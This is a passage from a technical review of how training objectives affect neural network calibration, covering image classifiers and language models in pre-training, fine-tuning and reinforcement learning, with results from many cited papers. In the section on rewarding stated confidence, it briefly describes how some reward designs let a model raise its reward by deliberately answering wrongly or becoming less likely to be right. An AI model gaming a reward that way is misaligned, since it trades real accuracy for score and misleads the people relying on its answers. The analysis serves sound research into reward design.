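Weight decay penalises the weights, so it affects the logits only indirectly. Mukhoti and colleagues did not vary it in these comparisons, so we can't use their tables to compare it with changing the loss. In the one-weight example, even a tenfold change in the penalty hardly changed the confidence, which suggests that weight decay is a weak way to control it.

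Penalising the logits directly has a more predictable effect. Adding α times the sum of the logits' absolute values to cross-entropy stops the true class's logit from growing once its cross-entropy gradient, 1 − p, has fallen to α. With α = 0.05, this happens at a confidence of 0.95. For ten classes, label smoothing with 0.05 has the same optimum.

### Is cross-entropy better once one can recalibrate?

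Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that these methods solve a problem that temperature scaling would solve anyway, and leave less for it to improve. They trained a 32-layer ResNet five times with each loss:

| ECE before and after temperature scaling | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.43% → 0.95% | 19.53% → 1.35% | 3.03% → 0.72% |
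| Label smoothing | 2.72% → 2.54% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 1.84% → 1.35% |
| Penalty on the logits | 2.93% → 2.71% | 8.07% → 3.92% | 1.85% → 1.22% |
| Focal loss | 3.00% → 1.39% | 2.34% → 2.14% | 1.01% → 0.80% |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE before scaling and the lowest after it on all three datasets.

They attribute this to the other losses erasing differences between easy and hard examples. They measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and tended to differ between images learned early and images learned late. Label smoothing and the penalty on logits squeezed the largest logits into a narrow range. A temperature multiplies every logit by the same number, so it can't recreate a difference that training has removed. This fits the lower AUROC for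 errors that Zhu and colleagues found with label smoothing.

Two features of the experiment weaken the case against focal loss. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method using ECE measured on the test data before scaling, and a different strength might have done better after scaling. Focal loss also reduced accuracy in their tests, by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on CIFAR-100, but did not in the runs by Mukhoti and colleagues.

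Log-loss after scaling is a better test of whether information has been lost. A later study, Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, gives this figure for ResNet-50s averaged over five seeds. The table sets it beside the earlier results from Mukhoti and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 for the images and other networks for the two text datasets:

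| Log-loss after scaling, cross-entropy / FLSD-53 | Mukhoti and colleagues | Komisarenko and Kull |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.204 / 0.174 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.068 / 0.883 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.210 / 2.050 | 2.21 / 2.02 |
| 20 Newsgroups (articles by topic) | 0.880 / 0.940 | not tested |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 0.411 / 0.497 | not tested |

Only Tiny-ImageNet favours focal loss in both studies. The CIFAR results conflict, perhaps partly because Mukhoti and colleagues chose temperatures by ECE, which can leave log-loss higher than necessary. On the two text datasets, cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling was better. So Wang and colleagues are right that a low ECE before scaling is a poor reason to prefer a loss, but their stronger claim, that restraining confidence during training harms the final result, doesn't hold everywhere.

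They also tried the opposite of focal loss. Inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, gives more weight to examples the network already gets right. At γ = 3, its gradient is about 5.8 times that of cross-entropy at p = 0.9 and half that of cross-entropy at p = 0.1. Overconfidence usually got worse before temperature scaling, but after scaling, ECE was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. No single loss was best on every dataset, since cross-entropy remained good on SVHN and mild focal loss did best on 20 Newsgroups. Inverse focal loss also lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 when they recalibrated by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin.

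### Why one value of γ can overshoot

Focal loss isn't a proper loss, which means that the true probabilities don't minimise it. If a class occurs 80% of the time among identical inputs, cross-entropy is lowest for a prediction of 0.8, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a little over 0.62. Komisarenko and Kull asked why a loss with this apparent flaw should give well-calibrated networks.

They proved that focal loss is the same as a proper loss applied to a sharpened version of the network's output. With two classes, an output q becomes

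c(q) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^γ × A/B)

where A = (1 − q) − γ·q·ln q and B = q − γ·(1 − q)·ln(1 − q). For γ = 2, this turns 0.627 into 0.8. Training makes the sharpened probabilities c(q) fit the training labels, but the user reads q, which is less confident.

The sharpening is close to temperature scaling with T below 1. With two classes, the equivalent temperature always lies between 1/(γ + 1) and 1/(γ + 1 − ln(γ + 1)/2), which is 0.25 to 0.30 for γ = 3. With more classes, the effect is weaker and a single temperature no longer reproduces it exactly. For three classes, the mismatch reaches 8 percentage points at γ = 9.

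According to Komisarenko and Kull, a cross-entropy network that fits its training data typically needs a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data, while focal loss's built-in sharpening corresponds to a temperature of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the usual values of γ. These temperatures multiply to about 1, so focal loss makes the network underconfident on the training data by about as much as it would otherwise be overconfident on test data.

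This explains why focal loss needs so little temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. It also implies that focal loss will make a network underconfident if the network does nearly as well on new data as on its training data, because there is then little overconfidence to cancel. But the Brier loss is proper and still needed a temperature of only 1.1 on CIFAR-10, so how quickly the gradient shrinks near p = 1 seems to matter as well as whether the loss is proper.

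The overshoot is easy to find in published results. On the film reviews, γ = 3 raised the ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, and the best temperature fell to 0.5, which indicates strong underconfidence. In *AdaFocal*, Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With cross-entropy, the model was already slightly underconfident and had an ECE of 2.93%, compared with 16.77% for FLSD-53.

Even on CIFAR-10, no single γ suited all inputs. Ghosh and colleagues sorted validation images by confidence into 15 equal groups. In the least confident group, γ = 4 or 5 gave the best calibration and γ = 3 left the network overconfident. In the middle group, γ = 3 was about right and the higher values made the network underconfident.

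Their method, AdaFocal, adjusts γ separately for each group b after every epoch:

new γ_b = old γ_b × exp(C_b − A_b)

C_b and A_b are the group's mean confidence and accuracy on validation data. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1, γ rises by about 10%. If γ falls below 0.2, the method switches to inverse focal loss, which raises confidence. Each training example uses the γ of the group its true-class probability falls into. The method keeps γ at or below 20 for focal loss and at or above −2 for inverse focal loss, so its magnitude can't grow without limit.

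In the AdaFocal paper's tests, AdaFocal gave a ResNet-50 an ECE of 0.66% on CIFAR-10 and 1.36% on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.63% and 5.64% for FLSD-53. Its classification error on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher, at 5.30%. On ImageNet, AdaFocal switched to inverse focal loss in nearly every group and reached an ECE of 1.87%, but cross-entropy with a temperature of 0.88 did better, at 1.50%.

Komisarenko and Kull did not closely reproduce these results. They followed the published settings and consulted Ghosh and colleagues, but got an ECE of 1.80% on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling, compared with the reported 0.44%. They suspect the gap comes from a small difference in settings, such as the exact weight decay. If the method is that sensitive, it would need checking on each new task.

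Komisarenko and Kull also propose applying the sharpening map after training, together with a temperature. For cross-entropy networks, this lowered ECE from 1.03% to 0.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.01% to 2.13% on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in log-loss. The method needs no retraining, but it requires a search over two numbers instead of one.

### Removing the part of the update that only rescales

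If growing weights cause excess confidence, one could change the optimiser and keep cross-entropy. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, tested a method called OrthoGrad, which removes from each layer's gradient the part that points along the layer's weights w:

new gradient = gradient − ((w · gradient) / (w · w)) × w

After removing the gradient's component along the weights, the method rescales the remainder to the original gradient's length. In a homogeneous network, a step along the weights multiplies all the logits by the same factor and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Without that component, an update has to lower the loss by changing the decision boundary.

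Hedges proved that a version without the stretching converges to a point where only rescaling the weights could lower the loss further. The proof doesn't cover the version used in most of the experiments, though a comparison over ten seeds found no significant difference between the two versions.

The main test used a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, a setting in which networks become badly overconfident. The table compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with OrthoGrad:

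| | ResNet-18, 20 seeds | Wide ResNet, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% → 75.3% | 78.5% → 79.0% |
| Log-loss | 1.26 → 1.19 | 1.05 → 0.88 |
| Mean entropy, in nats | 0.208 → 0.224 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| ECE | 16.8% → 16.1% | 14% → 12% |
| Mean largest logit | 13.6 → 13.0 | 12.1 → 8.7 |

The effect on the logits is consistent, but the networks are still far too confident. With OrthoGrad, the ResNet-18 had a mean confidence of 0.914, 16 percentage points above its accuracy, and the change in its ECE was not statistically significant. Temperature scaling removed the advantage in calibration, as the ResNet-18 then had an ECE of 1.5% both with and without OrthoGrad.

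The total size of the ResNet-18's weights was also the same with and without OrthoGrad (79.7). Batch normalisation may explain this, because where it cancels the effect of the weights' size, the gradient has almost no component along the weights for OrthoGrad to remove. OrthoGrad probably changes little except the last layer. Even there it can't keep the size of the weights constant, because a step at right angles to a vector makes the vector slightly longer.

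Hedges also ran one seed of each for 1,000 epochs. OrthoGrad's accuracy was lower on clean images (65.8% against 70.5%) and higher on heavily corrupted ones (55% against 51%). A single run of each can't show whether either difference is real.

### Losses that reach zero

A loss can also stop the growth completely, if it reaches exactly zero at a finite score. Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, study a family that contains both kinds. For two classes, let z be the score in favour of the true class. Each loss in the family comes from a convex function φ of a probability μ:

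loss(z) = the largest value of −zμ − φ(μ) for μ between 0 and 1

Choosing φ(μ) = μ ln μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ), the negative of the entropy, gives cross-entropy. Choosing φ(μ) = 2μ² − 2μ gives a loss of (2 − z)²/8 for z between −2 and 2, and zero for every z above 2. If the slope of φ at μ = 0 is finite, the loss reaches zero at a score equal to minus that slope, which is 2 for the quadratic φ. For cross-entropy the slope is infinite, so the loss never reaches zero at any finite score.

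Once every training example has passed the score at which the loss is zero, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. Bao and colleagues showed this on four points in two dimensions, where the weights kept growing under cross-entropy but levelled off under the quadratic example. They also proved that, on linearly separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size can bring some of these losses below a small ε in a number of steps proportional to ε^(−1/2) or even ε^(−1/3). Their guarantee for cross-entropy is about ε^(−1) steps.

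Bao and colleagues did not measure calibration, and mention overconfidence only as a possible harm of endless growth. Bounded weights would not guarantee sensible probabilities. The maximising μ is the probability that the quadratic loss assigns to the wrong class, and it equals (2 − z)/4 until it reaches 0 or 1. A test input with a score of −2 or lower would therefore have a true-class probability of exactly zero and an infinite log-loss. To avoid this, one would have to convert the scores to probabilities another way, or recalibrate them.

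### Widening the margins around training images

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* takes almost the opposite approach with CalMO, a training objective that aims for large margins which also survive small changes to the image. It adds two penalties to cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.5 × R_rob + 0.01 × R_smooth

R_rob measures how much the predictions for an image and an altered copy differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The copy is made by taking three gradient steps to raise the loss as much as possible while changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. R_smooth is the squared slope of the margin with respect to the pixels. The reasoning is that a large margin at a training image helps little on similar test images if it falls sharply a short distance away.

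The experiments trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 updates, about 26 epochs:

| Optimiser | Accuracy, cross-entropy → CalMO | Test ECE, cross-entropy → CalMO |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% → 80.1% | 8.1% → 5.6% |
| AdamW | 80.7% → 83.2% | 6.1% → 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% → 81.7% | 6.5% → 1.9% |
| SAM | 85.0% → 85.2% | 2.0% → 1.7% |

Muon gained the most, but only with both penalties together. With SGD, the smoothness penalty alone did slightly better than CalMO, and with AdamW, the robustness penalty alone had the lowest ECE.

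SAM with plain cross-entropy is a simpler remedy. In the same comparison, it was as well calibrated as Muon with CalMO, with an ECE of 2.0%, and more accurate, at 85.0%. Adding CalMO to SAM reduced ECE to 1.7%, but that difference is within the variation between runs. Longer training with cross-entropy did not catch up, because validation performance peaked well before 10,000 updates. The paper presents CalMO as a targeted intervention rather than a generally better objective, and leaves language models and larger image collections to later work.

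### When to change training and when to recalibrate

| Situation | Reasonable first step | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The network is already trained and labelled validation data are available | Fit a temperature | It halved the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's log-loss without retraining |
| The raw probabilities must be usable, with no later correction | Train with FLSD-53 or the Brier loss, and check accuracy | ECE fell from 4.35% to 1.55% and 1.82% on CIFAR-10; the Brier loss cost accuracy on some harder tasks |
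| Log-loss stays high even after scaling | Compare focal loss with cross-entropy, scaling both | Focal loss won on Tiny-ImageNet in two studies, lost on two text datasets, and gave mixed results on CIFAR |
| Cross-entropy already needs a temperature near or below 1 | Keep cross-entropy | FLSD-53 raised ECE from 2.93% to 16.77% on ImageNet |
| Users reject doubtful answers | Try SAM or weight averaging, and compare risk at fixed coverage | Label smoothing and focal loss did not improve AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 |
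| The aim is to test whether growing logits cause the problem | Train with and without OrthoGrad, and log the logits | It lowered the logits at equal accuracy, but only in small tests |

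## Applying the check to language models

A language model uses the softmax to give a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words and word fragments. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them, so one prediction can have an entropy of up to 10.8 nats. To write an answer, the model draws one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's log-loss is the sum of the tokens' log-losses.

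"Right" and "wrong" need a new definition for language models, because the true class at each position in a text is whatever token the writer happened to use, and a model that prefers a synonym hasn't made an error in any useful sense. Complete answers can also be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Rome" has 0.1. If the answer key says "Paris", the log-loss is 0.92 and the entropy over the four strings is 1.28 nats, which makes the model look very unsure. After merging the three wordings, Paris has a probability of 0.9, the log-loss is 0.11 and the entropy is 0.33 nats. The split into right and wrong has to use these merged answers.

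### Which entropy to log

| Task | Entropy | Log-loss | Right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Over the answer options | Of the correct option | The most probable option is correct |
| Predicting a fixed text | Over the vocabulary, at each position | Of the token that actually follows | The most probable token matches (says little about meaning) |
| Free answers | Over sampled answers grouped by meaning | Minus the logarithm of the correct group's share | The largest group is correct |

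In a multiple-choice test, the option letters compete with every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose B is the correct option, and a model prefers A both before and after fine-tuning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125, 0.0125 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Total for the four letters | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Probabilities divided by that total | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
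| Entropy over the options, in nats | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| Log-loss of B over the options | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Log-loss of B over the whole vocabulary | 3.69 | 3.00 |

Entropy over the answer options alone falls by about two thirds and log-loss over the same options more than doubles, so the model has become more confident in its wrong answer. Log-loss over the whole vocabulary falls, but only because the model has learned to reply with a letter. Dividing each option letter's probability by the total probability of all the option letters removes this effect.

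For open-ended answers, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1. For most tasks, a second language model extracted a short answer from each response and grouped answers with the same meaning. The largest group's share is the confidence, and the entropy of the shares measures uncertainty about the answer itself. The method is weakest on confident errors. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.02, it is missing from 36% of 50-response samples, and the estimated log-loss is then infinite. Fifty responses are also too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

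Papers on reinforcement learning usually report a different quantity, policy entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as the next-token entropy averaged over all positions in the responses that the model generates. Most of those positions concern wording, so policy entropy can be high even when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. It also poorly predicts whether a single response is correct. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that in most of the post-trained models it examined, correct responses had lower entropy on average than wrong ones, but in many models about half of the wrong responses had below-average entropy.

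### Pre-training: one pass over new text

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, often training on each passage only once. Its logits are unlikely to grow endlessly, because each batch is new and training on confident errors lowers the model's confidence. The same reasoning applies to the image networks that Carrell and colleagues trained on new images in every epoch. The same words are also followed by different tokens in different texts, so the model needs intermediate probabilities to reach the lowest achievable loss.

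Nakkiran and colleagues make this argument precise for whole answers. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on many questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of every wording of its preferred answer so that they total 0.6 would reduce the log-loss for predicting whether that answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment, based only on the confidence, can lower its log-loss. They then assume, with partial support, that pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused. To make the adjustment, a model must be able to estimate its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token.

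This predicts good calibration for direct answers but not for chain-of-thought answers, where the model works through a problem before answering. More than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models agreed with the prediction. Models with only pre-training, including those with under a billion weights, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. With chain of thought, they were underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

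These tests cover the overall calibration of finished models, not the entropy or log-loss of wrong answers during pre-training. An older study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found that calibration improved during pre-training.

### Fine-tuning: several passes over a small dataset

Fine-tuning often repeats a few thousand examples several times, which makes overfitting a risk again. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 8,850 chat conversations for six epochs and repeated the run eight times. They compared the raw model after each epoch with a model made by averaging the weights of all checkpoints so far and then fitting one temperature.

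Between epochs 1 and 2, the raw model's perplexity and next-token error got worse while those of the averaged and rescaled version improved. Between epochs 2 and 3, the raw model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell while the corrected version's rose. Without any correction, the best perplexity was 3.76, a log-loss of 1.32 nats per token. Averaging and rescaling, with the stopping epoch chosen by the corrected result, lowered this to 3.46, or 1.24 nats.

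Growing logits can't fully explain the decline in the raw model, because the token error rose too. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the model also learns spurious patterns from noisy examples, and that averaging the weights suppresses them. They didn't analyze right and wrong predictions separately. They also tested BERT, an older text model, on five-class restaurant and shop ratings. Log-loss was lowest after about two epochs and classification error after about nine, though the epoch with the lowest error varied widely between runs.

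Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, a paper from the UncertaiNLP workshop, followed GPT-2 through 3,000 updates on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with five random seeds. In every run, confidence rose and calibration got worse:

| Updates | Entropy, in nats | ECE on Wikipedia text | ECE on news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1,500 | 1.354 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 1,550 to 2,900 | 1.302 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
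| 2,950 to 3,000 | 1.296 | 0.006 | 0.040 |

Durai calls the middle period a danger zone, which seems too strong. ECE rose by only about 0.1 percentage points on Wikipedia text and 0.7 points on news text. Durai doesn't say how often the training repeated the text. Average entropy was already 1.35 nats in the first half of the run, far below the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess, so the models probably started from pretrained weights. If so, the results are evidence about continued training on a small dataset rather than about pre-training. The averages cover all tokens, whether the models predicted them correctly or not.

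Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, come closer to the question of confident errors. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, training it to give the answer without any working. On 500 test problems they measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is right:

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
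|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single answers became more likely to be right, but large sets of answers became less likely to contain a right one. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, its pass@N on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that is certain and right on one problem but certain and wrong on another has an average pass@N of 50% for every N. A model with p = 0.1 on both problems has a pass@N of 10% at N = 1 and 81% at N = 16.

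The last column of the table therefore reflects log-loss on the hardest problems. With 4,000 samples, the chance of finding the right answer drops below one half when p is under about 1 in 6,000, a log-loss of 8.7 nats. The fall from 82.5% to 63.0% means that the right answer's probability dropped below roughly this level on a net of about 100 of the 500 problems. All four rows cover the same problems, so regrouping can't have caused the fall.

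Chen and colleagues also found that the probability the model gave its preferred answer rose from epoch to epoch, and that by the end only a small fraction of its highly confident answers were right. They did not plot the wrong answers separately over time. They attribute the rise to cross-entropy training, which keeps increasing confidence on examples the model already gets right. Consistent with this, training on the easiest problems was already lowering pass@N near the end of the first epoch.

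Their remedy trains on −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N) instead of −ln p. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For N = 256, this factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 0.1. It works like a much stronger focal loss, and training with it raised confidence far less. The method suits people who can check many answers automatically, but not those who need the first answer to be right.

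Comparisons of finished chat models are harder to interpret because developers often combine fine-tuning on examples with other kinds of training, and these comparisons don't separate their effects. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the models' chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE.

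Nakkiran and colleagues compared calibration across training stages for one family of models based on Mistral-7B. The version fine-tuned with cross-entropy remained fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, was much worse. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, however, found that instruction tuning seriously harmed calibration, and that longer tuning did more harm. The two results are compatible if brief fine-tuning is mostly harmless and repetition causes the harm.

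### Reinforcement learning: a different objective

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to a question and a program checks the final answers. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, computes each response's score by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores.

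This reward favours certainty even when the model can't know the answer. Suppose the model can't tell apart a set of questions whose correct answer is A 60% of the time and B 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Answering in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whereas always answering A earns 0.6. The policy with the highest reward therefore has an entropy of zero, a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 60%. The logits must still grow to produce such confidence, but the objective causes that growth, so new questions would not reverse it the way new text does in pre-training.

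A model can maximize the reward by putting all the probability on a single right response, but it doesn't have to, because splitting the probability between two right responses earns the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that every optimum puts all the probability on a single response, which isn't quite right.

Entropy usually falls a long way. In *ReCo* (2026), the entropy of a small Qwen mathematics model ended at 0.041 nats with GRPO and 0.164 nats with a reweighted version of GRPO.

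Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured the average log-probability per token separately for right and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a higher average for right responses than for wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The rise is largely the same change as the fall in entropy, since the average log-probability of responses drawn from a model is minus their entropy. The smaller gap is more informative, because it suggests that confidence became worse at separating right responses from wrong ones.

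Jin and colleagues also changed entropy directly. A term that penalised entropy made both effects stronger, and a term that rewarded it made them weaker. In a separate run, they held entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, still rose and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO. So entropy doesn't have to fall for accuracy to rise. Most of the fall came from reinforcing above-average responses rather than from penalising the others. Entropy fell faster when the algorithm made more updates on each batch, and fell further when the questions were less varied, so repetition seems to add to the objective's effect.

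Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, tracked wrong responses on held-out questions every 25 updates. For each, they calculated

c = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

With GRPO, a growing number of wrong responses had a large positive c. Xu and colleagues call any wrong response with a positive c overconfident, but a positive c can also result from how they sampled the responses. They drew them from the trained model, so the sample favours responses to which that model assigns high probability. Averaged over all the model's responses, c is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and can't be negative. Using a fixed set of wrong responses from the starting model or a separate model would avoid this bias.

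Their tests also show the same trade-off as in fine-tuning, though less consistently. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 from 63.0% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@32 from 93.5% to 91.3%. On AIME 2025, it raised both. GRPO gives every wrong response in a group the same score, so Xu and colleagues multiplied each one's penalty by 1 + ln(1 + e^c), which grows with c. Pass@32 on the 500 problems then rose to 94.3%. Part of this gain may come from penalizing all errors more heavily, because the factor is already 1.69 at c = 0. A version that increased the penalty only for errors with c above zero reached 93.1%.

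Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and reported that its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They did not plot wrong answers separately, but the trained model got only 42.5% right. Even if its confidence in every right answer was 1, its confidence in the wrong ones averaged at least (0.98 − 0.425) / 0.575 ≈ 0.965.

Their calibration figures are less clear. Over five sets of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, while a measure of overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, the overconfidence measure can't exceed ECE, because it sums only some of the same terms. They may have averaged it over only the overconfident bins. The fall in ECE is easier to explain, since accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, closer to the model's already high confidence.

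*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that, on several tests, a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an older model trained on human preferences. It also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix. Ma and colleagues did not test a temperature, but they fitted a separate confidence predictor to the GRPO model's token statistics. The predictor's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.575, compared with 0.749 for the model's own probabilities.

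### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example as "90%", and training can reward it for stating that number accurately. The best-known reward of this kind, RLCR, is described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026):

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is now the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The reward therefore encourages both calibrated confidence and more right answers.

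Without the first term, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), and a model could reach the maximum of zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns of this. The choice of penalty matters too. If log-loss replaces the squared error at the same weight, the best expected reward is p minus the entropy of an event with probability p. Below p = 0.27, this rises as p falls, so on hard questions the model could increase its reward by becoming less likely to be right.

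Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately and applies each reward only to its own tokens. The figures are averages over the five sets of mathematics problems, with stated confidence:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
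| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

GRPO lowered the AUROC for errors from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, while RLCR raised it to 0.753. Ma and colleagues argue that combined rewards such as RLCR's reduce accuracy, because in an overconfident model the updates that improve calibration conflict with those that improve accuracy. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, but that test has only 30 problems. Over all five test sets, RLCR's accuracy was less than a point below that of GRPO with stated confidence. GRPO reached 60.4% when Ma and colleagues read confidence from token probabilities instead, so most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from requiring the model to state a confidence.

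A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence signal is coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidences cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training with RLCR or DCPO. This is likely because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out, training can only reward confidence values the model produces. A model that almost always states 95% rarely gets the chance to learn when 60% would have been better.
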